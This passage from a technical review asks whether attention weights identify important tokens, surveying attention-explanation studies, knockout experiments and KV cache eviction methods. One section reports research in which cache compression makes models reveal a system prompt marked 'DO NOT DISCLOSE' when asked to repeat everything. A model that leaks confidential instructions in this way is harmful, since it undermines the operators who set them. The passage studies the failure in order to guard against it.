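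For each text, "Attention is not Explanation" searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights were highest on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the model gave the same prediction with both. Shuffling the weights at random also often changed the prediction very little. An exception was recognising patients with diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are enough to identify the condition and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

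Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed highly attended items instead. Their classifiers had five or ten classes, and most of the reported results come from models that attend to whole sentences. Setting the largest attention weight to zero and rescaling the others usually changed the output more than doing the same with a random sentence's weight. But it changed the chosen class in only about 9 to 14% of texts, perhaps because several sentences often supported the same class.

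Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

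Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding other weights that give the same prediction does not discredit the original ones. Such weights are also easy to find. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, and the prediction is a single number. For a review of that length, 178 weights can vary freely because all 179 must sum to 1, and holding the prediction fixed removes only one more degree of freedom.

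Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen substitute weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes attention. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to reproduce the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. The new models' weights did differ, but by less than Jain and Wallace's substitutes. Retraining the original model from different random starting points also changed its attention considerably on some texts, so part of the difference was ordinary variation between training runs.

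They then tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They inserted the weights into a simple network that processes each word without its context, and trained that network on the same task. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means perfect classification.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
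| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful than the substitutes on three of the four tasks. On both sets of film reviews, the substitutes did worse than equal weights. The substitutes were just as good as the original weights on the anemia task, so the original objection still holds there.

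Later papers disagreed about how much this reply proves. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a model trained to copy the original model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention. The smaller differences that Wiegreffe and Pinter found may therefore reflect their training method. But *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training could not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. Substitute attention weights may be easy to find mainly when a model has few possible outputs.

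Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, "Attention is not not Explanation," weakens the argument from substitute weights in "Attention is not Explanation." It does not refute the low correlations that the original paper found between attention weights and other measures of token importance, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of the paper convincing.

### From classifiers to language models

Much of this evidence does not carry over to current language models. The classifiers applied attention in one or two places, and the experiments changed the weights only in the last one, just before the output. A language model has many heads in many layers, so changing early weights alters the vectors passed to later layers. It also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while the classifiers chose among two to ten classes. Serrano and Smith warn that almost any intervention might change the top choice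 of such a model, and that attention with several heads could behave differently from the attention they tested.

The finding about encoders also applies to transformers. Attention matched importance better when each word's vector contained information about only that word. In a transformer, only the vectors entering the first layer meet this condition.

The 2019 papers also treated attention as one question, but choosing tokens by a cumulative score relies on three separate claims:

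1. The output depends on attention, so blocking a head from reading a position can change what the model writes.
2. The size of the weight ranks positions correctly, so those with larger weights have larger effects.
3. Adding the weights over heads preserves this ranking.

Attention can affect the output even when the size of a weight is a poor guide to the token's importance. The 2019 experiments with substitute weights mainly test whether the output depends on attention, while the correlation and removal experiments test whether the size of the weights ranks words correctly. Even if the weights in the relevant head rank the tokens correctly, the sum over all heads may not, as in the agreement example where "cabinet" overtook "keys". The early experiments could not test the effect of adding heads because their classifiers had only one set of weights.

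### Blocking attention and adding more

The knockouts on names showed that a model's answer can depend on attention to particular positions. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found such a dependence over hundreds of tokens. It studied three models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their reasoning tends to be much longer when it starts with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it starts with "First" or "To".

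The opening word could have this effect only because it changes the text that soon follows. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of the model's reasoning, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. On school mathematics problems, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 to 419 tokens on average, while the share of correct answers fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The other 199 tokens were the same, so the first token's influence must have passed through the model's internal states.

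The first reasoning token could still have influenced later tokens indirectly, through the states of the tokens in between. Liu and colleagues therefore blocked direct attention to it, in all layers and heads, at the later positions where next-token probabilities differed most between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay". This reduced the difference in reasoning length by 51 to 96%, although they blocked attention at no more than 23% of positions, and often under 10%. Blocking it at every third position instead reduced the difference less in every comparison.

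This is strong evidence that attention to a single early token can shape a long output. But the researchers chose the positions by how sensitive their predictions were, so the experiment does not show that choosing by large attention weights would have picked the same ones. They also blocked all the selected positions together, so they did not measure how much each one matters. All three models learned from the outputs of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

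The experiment by Dangal and Shakya went in the other direction and increased attention. They worked with function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. If these words pass on context, more attention to them might improve predictions. In every head and layer, the researchers added a constant δ to the attention score of each function word before the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + δⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ + δₘ), where δ is zero for all other words

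The experiments used values of δ from 0.1 to 2. At δ = 2, attention to function words five tokens back increased by 16 to 24%.

| Model | Random seeds | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | none that was significant |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.8 points better at 15 tokens, 1.5 worse at 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | none that was significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | up to 5.0 points worse |

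Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than driving it. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The largest model has about 3 billion parameters, two of the four models had only two seeds, and they do not define "degradation," the outcome they report for this test. They also checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

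The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. A δ of 2 multiplies a function word's weight relative to any other word by e², or about 7.4, so a rise of 16 to 24% is surprisingly small. In OPT-1.3B, the weight before the change was 0.0113, the same as the average over all tokens at that distance. The check may therefore have included other words. If so, the increase for function words was larger than reported.

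Attention to function words could be useful even if the null result were reliable. The model may already use the relevant information from them, or most of the added attention may go to heads that copy nothing relevant. In OPT-1.3B, at 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions with line breaks lowered the probability of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did. The prepositions therefore seem to matter in this model, but extra attention to them brought no overall gain. This suggests that raising a token's attention weight does not by itself increase its useful contribution.

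### Ranking positions by weight

Dangal and Shakya also conclude from their test with four competing facts that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict retrieval. The comparison between OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B does not support this. GPT-2, where attention falls fastest, retrieved worst of the three, but it scored below the 25% expected by chance. Only the other two models could do the task, and they also differ in architecture and training, so comparing them can't show whether the rate predicts retrieval.

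*Deneb-Vritra* gives clearer evidence by intervening on different groups of tokens in one model, the encoder Laya, which computes a score for each option at a marker token in front of it. In the middle layers, 27.4% of the markers' attention went to the question. Much less went to the option's own name, which received 12.3% in the six layers where its share was largest. Yet blocking the markers from attending to the name in layers 14–17 lowered the rate at which the model followed the name by about 50 percentage points. Blocking them from attending to the question in any four neighbouring layers changed that rate by at most 2.8 points.

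Attention per token therefore ranks the two groups correctly, but total attention does not, because it favours long passages. The question made up 14.9% of the tokens and received less than twice its share of the attention. The option's name and description together made up only 2.5%, so in those six layers the name alone received at least five times its share.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that did ranked third in attention. The evidence is weak because the attention figures cover only 36 matched cases and come from a single layer, averaged over its heads.

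Whether a highly attended position seems to matter can depend on which outcome is measured. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested models that generate an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many steps. At each step, they found the position that received the most attention in each head and blocked all attention to it. In Stable Diffusion 3, this position received about 9.5% of the attention on average in the middle layer they mainly studied.

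Over 553 prompts, blocking this position did not measurably change how well the image matched the prompt or the image's score from a model trained on human preferences. But the image changed a great deal. In a separate test on 64 prompts, blocking this position in all heads produced a perceptual difference of 0.347 from the original image, compared with 0.053 for a random position.

The position was thus unnecessary for a good image but had a large effect on which image the model produced. When Wu and Summa blocked 10 or 50 positions, preference ratings also fell more than when they blocked random positions, but the match with the prompt stayed the same.

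The sixfold difference suggests that attention helps to find influential positions. However, nearly all of the most attended positions belonged to the text prompt. If the random positions came from the whole sequence, most of them were probably image positions, so the difference may be partly due to comparing text with image. The result also may not hold for language models, because diffusion models let every position attend to every other.

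Liu and colleagues also compared attention with effect, but only for the first reasoning token, across many positions that attend to it. Positions that gave this token more attention tended to be more sensitive to it, with average rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. After correcting for how far into the reasoning each position came, the correlations were still 0.25 to 0.38. Attention therefore modestly predicted where this token had influence. Choosing tokens by a cumulative score is harder, because it requires comparing different tokens.

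### Comparing layers

Adding up attention over layers would be reasonable if the layers that attend most to a token were also the ones where it has the most effect. *Deneb-Vritra* provides some evidence that they are. For each of 13 groups of four neighbouring layers, the researchers measured the markers' attention to the option's name and how much blocking that attention reduced the model's tendency to follow the name. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.73, but neighbouring groups share two layers, so the 13 measurements are not independent. The researchers had predicted that the important layers would lie in the first third of the network, but found them in the middle.

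Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found the opposite. They optimised a single vector until a model could reproduce a whole passage from it, then put the vector in front of the passage. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a text from 61.9% to 40.8%, although the original passage was still in the input. The vector also received 20 to 60% of the attention in some layers, so this attention seemed a likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

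The researchers blocked attention to the vector in one layer at a time. Blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the passage, but blocking it in the late layers that attended to the vector most had almost no effect.

Blocking attention in one late layer might have little effect only because the other late layers compensate. To test this, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention in a growing number of layers. Accuracy returned to normal after they blocked only the first few layers. When they instead started from the last layer and worked backward, accuracy recovered little until they reached the early layers, so compensation among the late layers can't explain the result. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

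The two studies' results may differ because they followed different kinds of tokens. An option's name has content that the markers depend on, whereas the optimised vector was at the start of the input, where attention sinks usually form, so much of the attention to it in late layers may have been a sink effect. The vector is also unlike any real token, so the experiment shows that attention can suggest the wrong layers, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

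The same mismatch occurs when a model applies attention to its earlier layers instead of earlier tokens. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) describes a model in which each layer uses attention to weight the outputs of previous layers. At the inputs to its MLPs, the most recent output received 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.25. The initial token vector received less than half as much weight, but removing it lowered the log probability by 6.38.

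### Adding weights over heads

*Deneb-Vritra* also compared attention with effect for each of Laya's 448 heads. The researchers replaced each head's output in turn with its average and measured how much this reduced the lead of the option with the matching name over the one with the right description. The rank correlation between this effect and the head's attention to the name was 0.01, with an uncertainty range of −0.08 to 0.11. One head in layer 16 gave the name 74.8% of its attention, but no single head had a large effect, and removing one lowered the rate of following the name by at most 8.8 points.

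A correlation near zero can also arise when the effects are too noisy to measure. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that this noise is avoidable. Its rankings of a model's 144 heads by effect, made on two separate sets of examples, had a correlation of 0.974. The paper recommends using a continuous measure, because accuracy can hide changes in confidence, and comparing the results with those for random heads from the same layers. The Laya experiment used a continuous measure but ranked the heads on only 80 examples. The ranking held up modestly on new kinds of options, where removing the ten heads with the largest effects lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 66.9%, while removing ten random heads lowered it to 73.6%.

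Another explanation is that replacing a head's whole output removes what it copies from every token, not only from the name. Some of the largest effects were in layers 0, 11 and 12, but blocking the markers from reading the name in layers 0–11 did little. Heads in those layers probably affect the outcome in some other way, for example by preparing the vectors that later heads read. A closer test would block only attention from the markers to the name, one head at a time.

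For a cumulative score, what matters is whether ignoring these differences between heads changes the order of the tokens. Suppose that each of H heads has an effect eₕ on the answer and divides it among positions according to its attention weights. The effect-weighted score of position j can then be split into two parts:

Σₕ eₕaₕⱼ = ē · Sⱼ + H · cov(eₕ, aₕⱼ)

Here ē is the average effect of a head and Sⱼ is the ordinary sum of the weights. The covariance is positive when the more effective heads attend to position j more than the others do. If the covariance is about the same for all positions, the ordinary sum ranks the positions correctly, even if some heads have far larger effects than others.

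In the earlier example with 128 heads, this condition fails:

keys: .03 + .51 = .54
cabinet: .14 − .07 = .07

The first number in each line comes from the ordinary sum, which ranks "cabinet" above "keys". The second comes from the covariance, which reverses the order because the head that matters most attends to "keys".

The correlation of 0.01 means that a head's attention to the name does not predict how much the head matters. It does not prove that sums rank tokens wrongly, because they would rank tokens correctly if the covariance were near zero for every token.

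One way to avoid the problem is to include each head's measured effect in the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) does this by multiplying three quantities for each head and token: the change in the answer's probability from patching the head, the head's attention weight on the token, and the length of the token's value vector. The change in probability can be negative, so attention from a head that makes the answer less likely lowers a token's score.

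This method assumes that heads should not count equally, but does not test how often counting them equally ranks tokens in the wrong order. Testing that would require ranking the same tokens with and without the head effects, then replacing each token to see which ranking better predicts the change in the output. None of the 2026 experiments described here included this comparison. The closest evidence is the MACS test, in which averaging over heads did only slightly worse than taking the maximum.

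## Dropping low-attention tokens from a model's memory

KV cache eviction is the largest practical test of whether attention scores show which tokens matter. Systems that run language models delete the stored keys and values of tokens with low attention scores, and researchers check whether the model can still solve its tasks.

The cache grows because a model stores a key and a value for every token in every layer. With L layers, H key-value heads per layer and vectors of d numbers, a text of n tokens takes up

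2 × L × H × d × n numbers

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ForesightKV* that the cache for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, takes up 4.5 GB at 32,000 tokens. Memory therefore limits how many texts a GPU can generate at once. In their test, one GPU could handle 11 texts of this length with the full cache and 96 when each cache held about 1,000 tokens. The smaller cache raised total output per second almost tenfold.

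Deletion is permanent, so if the text later refers back to an evicted token, no new position can read its stored state. Sparse attention avoids this risk by keeping every entry and letting each new position read only a selection, so a token skipped now is still available later. But this saves only computation, not memory, as Wang and colleagues point out in *Random Attention*.

### What a good eviction result shows

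If a system evicts most of a model's cache and the model loses no accuracy, the evicted states were not needed for that task. The tokens themselves may still have been essential, like the status field in Li's order example, because later positions may already have held their information.

Dropping tokens can also change which problems a model solves without changing its accuracy. *EPIKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) tested RaaS, which keeps the tokens the model has attended to most recently, on 495 competition mathematics problems. With its cache limited to 1,024 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model got 149 problems wrong, the same number as with its full cache. But 42 of those were problems it had solved with the full cache, and it solved 42 others that it had failed. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

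### Results on long prompts

Attention scores do well on many ordinary tasks with long prompts. In *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Kim and Park (2026) compared methods on LongBench, whose tasks include summarising documents and answering questions about them, and on RULER, whose synthetic tests include finding planted facts. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B, with RULER prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

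| Share of cache evicted | LongBench, SnapKV | LongBench, TOVA | RULER, SnapKV | RULER, TOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 47.3 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| 25% | 46.7 | 46.9 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| 50% | 45.1 | 45.4 | 55.2 | 77.7 |
| 75% | 41.9 | 41.9 | 36.2 | 62.6 |
| 90% | 35.1 | 36.6 | 23.4 | 24.8 |

Evicting half the cache lowered scores by about two points on LongBench, but by 18 to 40 points on RULER. Ordinary documents often repeat or imply their main points, so the remaining tokens can probably make up for an evicted one. A planted fact that appears only once is lost when its tokens are evicted, unless later positions already contain that information. A good LongBench score is therefore weak evidence that a method would keep a name or a negation.

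### Tokens that go quiet and are needed again

During long reasoning, a model may give little attention to a token for many steps and then use it again. In *LazyEviction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in tokens from the problem's conditions and from intermediate results. They counted a token as active whenever its attention weight exceeded a small threshold, and recorded the longest gap between consecutive active steps. This gap was under 175 steps for 80% of tokens in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose solutions to competition problems could run to 8,000 tokens.

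TOVA looks only at the newest position's attention, so it can evict a token that will be needed later at any step when that token gets little attention. H2O keeps a running total of attention, which protects a token that received a lot earlier but not one that hasn't been used yet. *AvoKV-E* (2026) notes that a new token with little attention may be expendable, or may be too recent for later positions to have used it.

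LazyEviction waits a set number of steps between evictions and scores each token by its own history:

score = exp(−quiet/gap) + 1/gap

Here "quiet" is the number of steps since the token was last active, and "gap" is the longest it has gone between active steps so far. A token that has been quiet for 60 steps and has a gap of 100 scores 0.55 + 0.01 = 0.56. A token that has been quiet for only 20 steps but has a gap of 5 scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so the method evicts it first.

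The table shows the percentage of problems that a Llama reasoning model solved with half its usual cache.

| Method | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| LazyEviction | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| TOVA | 66.3 | 56.2 |
| H2O | 62.2 | 56.0 |
| RaaS | 39.9 | 58.2 |

RaaS probably did so badly on the school problems because it keeps the whole prompt. The prompts took up about half of a very small cache, which left little room for the reasoning.

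Part of LazyEviction's advantage comes from evicting less often. In a test with room for 192 tokens, its accuracy was 73.6 and H2O's was 66.3, but H2O rose to 70.0 when it also waited 25 steps between evictions. The evidence that tokens become active again is also weaker than it looks, because for this model a token counted as active with an attention weight of only 0.0005. The school problems and their solutions averaged 344 tokens, so that is about a sixth of an even share of attention, which would be about 0.003. A token's history does still help, since LazyEviction's accuracy fell from 73.6 to 69.7 without the term that compares the time since a token was last active with its longest gap between active steps.

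Kolawole and Smith studied how models fail after eviction. With the cache limited to 1,024 tokens, a Qwen reasoning model made 172 errors under H2O, compared with 104 with the full cache. Finished but wrong answers hardly changed (49 with the full cache, 48 with H2O), but solutions that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer rose from 55 to 124. Most of these were loops that a longer limit would not have ended. In one case, under an eviction rule that scored each token only once, a Llama model found the right answer, 2220, wrote "which is 2220" 279 times and then repeated the digit 2 until it reached the limit.

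Keeping the tokens that recent positions attend to made loops rarer. Keeping additional tokens, chosen by a score fixed when the model wrote them, usually made loops more common, so extra memory alone did not help. How the system numbers the remaining positions also matters. H2O was competitive when tokens kept their original position numbers, but it looped on every problem at the smallest cache size when Kolawole and Smith closed the gaps in the numbering after each eviction.

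### Questions that come after the cache is cut

SnapKV works best when the question is at the end of the prompt, but many systems build the cache before any question arrives. *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026) gives three examples: a search system that stores a cache for each document, a long system prompt that many users share, and a conversation whose next turn is unknown.

*KVzip* (2025) tested SnapKV on several questions about the same passage. SnapKV was accurate when it selected tokens anew for each question, but accuracy dropped sharply when the model answered later questions using the tokens selected for the first.

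KVzip still uses attention, but measures it from different reading positions. The model repeats the whole text, and each stored entry is scored by the highest attention weight it receives during the repetition. *EchoPress* (2026) measured the extra time at 2.1 to 2.2 times that of processing the text normally. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) reduces this extra time by picking informative tokens with a score that is quick to compute, then reprocessing only those. On 16,000-token RULER prompts with 2% of the cache kept, Qwen3-8B scored over 40 points higher with this method than with the next best. Attention can therefore guide severe eviction without seeing the question, if the reading positions are chosen to cover the text.

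### Instructions that disappear

A system prompt often contains several instructions, and eviction can remove one while leaving the rest intact. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*. Their system prompt contained a warning not to disclose the instructions, followed by a task instruction. They compressed only this prompt, then asked the model to repeat everything. They ran the test on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with five eviction methods, including SnapKV, TOVA and H2O.

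As the methods evicted more tokens, the models began to reveal the task instruction while still following it well. Leakage fell again at the highest compression, but only because the models had lost the text they would have revealed. Most methods kept a larger share of the task instruction than of the warning. This bias was especially strong in SnapKV and StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. When the warning came second, the models leaked less but followed the task instruction worse.

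The researchers tried two remedies at the same overall cache size. One never evicts the key phrase of the warning, which begins "DO NOT DISCLOSE". The other keeps the same fraction of each instruction. For a single score, they averaged the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Key phrase kept, Llama / Qwen | Equal fractions kept, Llama / Qwen |
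|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| SnapKV | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| TOVA | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| H2O | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

The suffix-like rule had the most room to improve, and some of the smaller improvements are within the uncertainty. Evicting the two instructions at similar rates is also not enough to prevent leaks. A fifth method, which scores tokens by the length of their key vectors, evicted both at nearly the same rate but still leaked because it kept the wrong tokens within each instruction.

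Later positions could have carried the warning forward, but the leaks show that the model still needed the warning's stored states. The key phrase contains a whole instruction, so the experiment can't show how much depended on the word "not".

The closest evidence on names comes from Dong and colleagues, who compared tokens the model had predicted confidently before eviction with tokens it had been unsure about. When memory was limited to 1,024 tokens, an attention-based method called R-KV raised the prediction error on the confident tokens by 147% in mathematics and 187% in summaries, compared with 52% and 142% on the unsure tokens. The new mistakes often involved numbers, symbols and names of things that had appeared earlier. The percentages somewhat overstate the contrast because confident predictions start with a very small error.

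### Evicting at random

If attention scores identify the tokens that matter, using them to choose which tokens to evict should work better than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues tested this on long reasoning with a rule that keeps the whole prompt and evicts other tokens at random, separately in each head. They compared it with SnapKV and three newer methods on mathematics, science and programming problems. R-KV adds a penalty to SnapKV's score for keys that resemble others in the cache, VaSE favours tokens whose value vectors contain a wide range of numbers, and TriAttention predicts future attention from the keys.

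Across three models, the random rule was significantly better in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one, programming with Qwen3-32B, where it scored 80.6% and TriAttention scored 83.4%. Programming prompts are long, and keeping them whole leaves less room in memory for the reasoning.

Most of the differences between the rules came from how much of the prompt they kept. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3-4B solved with each rule, before and after the researchers changed the rule to keep the prompt.

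| Rule | MATH-500 | With prompt kept | GPQA-Diamond | With prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 9.3 | 51.9 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 23.1 | 53.0 |

With the full cache, the model solved 93.9% and 56.2%. When the prompt was protected from eviction, even the suffix rule beat all three scored methods in this table.

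Random eviction works here because reasoning text repeats itself. The problem appears only once, in the prompt, but the model keeps restating the results it is using. Each head also stores its own copy of every token. To test this second redundancy, Wang and colleagues planted a fact such as "Let zq = 4729" in the model's reasoning and kept it only in chosen heads. The model recalled the number in 3% of cases with the best single head, 1% with the next best, 60% with those two together and 99% with all eight. On real problems, however, evicting the same random tokens from every head changed the score by at most 0.3 points, so the repetition in the text was enough.

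The random rule fails when a fact appears only once and outside the prompt, which is where a selection score should be most useful. Wang and colleagues stated a passcode in the text, let each method evict tokens 57 times, and then asked the model for the passcode. The random rule never recovered it, and SnapKV, which relies on recent attention alone, recovered it in 0.4% of cases. R-KV recovered it in 84%, probably because its penalty spares tokens that are unlike the rest.

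These results don't show that attention scores are worthless for long documents. A rule that keeps the whole prompt saves no memory when the document fills the cache. The experiments also leave out H2O, so they provide little evidence about cumulative attention over a whole text.

### Scores that go beyond past attention

Several methods try to measure more directly how evicting a token would change the output. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) scores each token by how much deleting it would change a head's output. The deletion formula for attention knockout gives this change as ‖o − v‖ · a/(1 − a), where o is the head's output and a and v are the token's attention weight and value vector. With room for 2,048 tokens, combining this score with TOVA raised Llama-3.1-8B's LongBench average from 37.5 to 38.2, and combining it with SnapKV raised the average from 39.6 to 40.1. With the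 full cache, the model averaged 49.2.

With H2O, the average rose from 16.9 to 33.3. However, the system evicted tokens while it was still reading the prompt, in blocks of 128, which may have hurt H2O especially. Dong and colleagues evicted tokens only once, after the whole prompt had been read, and H2O lost less than four points with half as much room in memory, though they used a different model.

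The formula is exact only for deleting one token from one head at the current step, but the system deleted many tokens at once, and future positions will have different attention weights. A version that replaces o with the average value vector takes less compute and did slightly better with SnapKV (40.7), so the benefit doesn't seem to come from precision about the current output.

Kim and Park look for indirect importance with PageRank, an algorithm that originally ranked web pages by their links. Their scores r start from a distribution u that favours recent tokens, and then repeatedly follow the attention weights P:

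new r = 0.85 · r · P + 0.15 · u

The method gives a token a high score if other high-scoring tokens attend to it, then multiplies each score by the length of the token's value vector. With half the cache evicted, its better version scored 86.6 on the RULER test, compared with 55.2 for SnapKV. But Expected Attention, which estimates future attention without following attention links between tokens, scored 86.7, so following the links adds little there. Two steps through the same layer's weights also don't trace a route that information takes, because every position in a layer reads the others before any of them has been updated. The steps can approximate such a route only if neighbouring layers attend in similar ways.

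ForesightKV learns to predict future attention. Dong and colleagues first measured how well eviction would work if future attention were known, by taking finished texts and keeping the tokens that would later receive the most attention. With room for 1,024 tokens, the model's prediction error rose by 7%, compared with 27% for H2O and 41% for SnapKV. Future attention is therefore a good guide to which stored states a model can discard, and much of the added error with H2O and SnapKV arises because past attention predicts future attention poorly.

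They then trained small networks to rank tokens by future attention, using each token's key, value and past attention. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 51.7% with its memory limited to 1,024 tokens. When the networks used only past attention, it scored 37.5%. Further training with reinforcement learning, which penalised large errors on tokens the model had been sure of, raised the score to 54.5%.

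Random eviction is hard to beat, even for ForesightKV. With room for about 2,000 tokens, ForesightKV kept 94% of Qwen3-4B's full-cache score on GPQA science questions, and Wang and colleagues' random rule did the same on the Diamond subset. The results are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different settings. SnapKV kept only 64% in the ForesightKV experiment, though some of that gap may come from losing the prompt.

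Kolawole and Smith compared cumulative attention with a causal measure of importance. They overwrote 32 tokens at a time in correct solutions, had the model produce the answer again, and marked the tokens as important if the answer changed. In certain middle layers, the size of the change in the residual stream from one position to the next tracked this importance more closely than cumulative attention did.

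Yet this signal alone was not the best basis for eviction. With room for 512 tokens in the cache, the Llama model scored 57.8% on MATH-500 using this signal, about the same as with H2O (56.6%) and well below RaaS (64.8%). The full method, EpiKV, reached 66.5% by ranking tokens within each stretch of text according to the attention they receive from the last eight generated tokens. It still relies on attention, but it recomputes the weights for a single layer, so it needs no stored attention matrix. Evidently, the tokens that matter to the whole solution are not always the ones useful for the next steps, and a cache must always keep the latter.

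EpiKV's practical advantage is that it works with FlashAttention. An 80 GB GPU ran out of memory on an 8,192-token prompt when reading the full attention weights, but it could process 65,536 tokens without reading them.

### Models that select tokens internally

Some current models choose which tokens to read as part of their normal operation, and at least one trained its selector on summed attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the lightning indexer, that scores every earlier position s for the current position t:

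Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ), summed over the indexer's own heads j

The main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring positions. Comparing all pairs of positions still takes more computation as the text grows, but the indexer needs much less of it than full attention would.

DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages. In the first, the model kept its full attention and its other parameters stayed fixed. For each position, the developers added up the attention weights over all heads in the layer and rescaled the sum to 1, which is the same as averaging the heads. They trained the indexer to match this target p by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

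loss = Σₛ pₛ · log(pₛ/p̂ₛ), where p̂ = softmax(I)

In the second stage, the model attended only to the selected tokens, and the indexer kept learning to match the heads' summed attention over them. Only the main model learned from errors in predicting text, so the indexer learned which tokens the heads attended to, but not directly whether those tokens improved the output.

Summing over heads is less risky here than in a short list of important tokens, because the indexer selects 2,048 tokens. Suppose a layer has 100 heads, and a token receives 5% of one head's attention and none from the others. Its average is 0.0005. Since the averages sum to 1, at most 2,000 tokens can have an average that high, so a perfect indexer would always select this one. A list of ten tokens could easily omit it.

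DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous model, and the new model scored four points higher on one independent test with long texts. But the second training stage covered 944 billion tokens, so the model had ample opportunity to adapt to its selector. The results therefore don't show that every token the original model needed could already be identified from its summed attention.

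Later systems use related training. *CISA* (2026) averages attention over the heads that share stored keys. It then reuses either one of the existing query projections or their average, whichever best matches the result. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) also begins with full attention, because an indexer that selected tokens from the start would have to follow a rapidly changing target while its own choices were almost random. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges neighbouring tokens into single entries before selecting among them. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), each entry covers four tokens, and each position reads 512 or 1,024 entries from a context of up to a million tokens.

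A selector can also be trained without imitating attention. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains a replacement selector as a search engine would be, to give high scores to entries that matter for the current query and low scores to others.

A trained selector can still miss parts of a relevant passage. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) examined one layer while the model answered a question about a line planted in its input. For the average question token, the selector picked 58% of that line's tokens, compared with 22% across all lines. It favoured the words that held the fact.

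## Choosing a selection rule and checking it

The right selection rule depends on how the selected positions will be used. A list meant to explain an answer should contain the tokens whose replacement would change that answer. A system trimming a cache needs to keep the stored states that later positions will still use. The main rules differ in what they measure and how much compute they require.

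| Rule | Extra computation per prompt | What it measures | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last k tokens | none | distance from the end | an early word determines the output |
| Summed attention | very little | how much all heads read from a position | heads that don't affect the answer dominate the sum |
| Attention weighted by head | very little, after one expensive fit | how much the useful heads read from a position | the prompt needs different heads |
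| Gradient-based estimate | one or more backward passes | the effect of a very small change | a larger change has a different effect |
| Ablation of each token | one run per token | the effect of removing that token alone | another token holds the same information |

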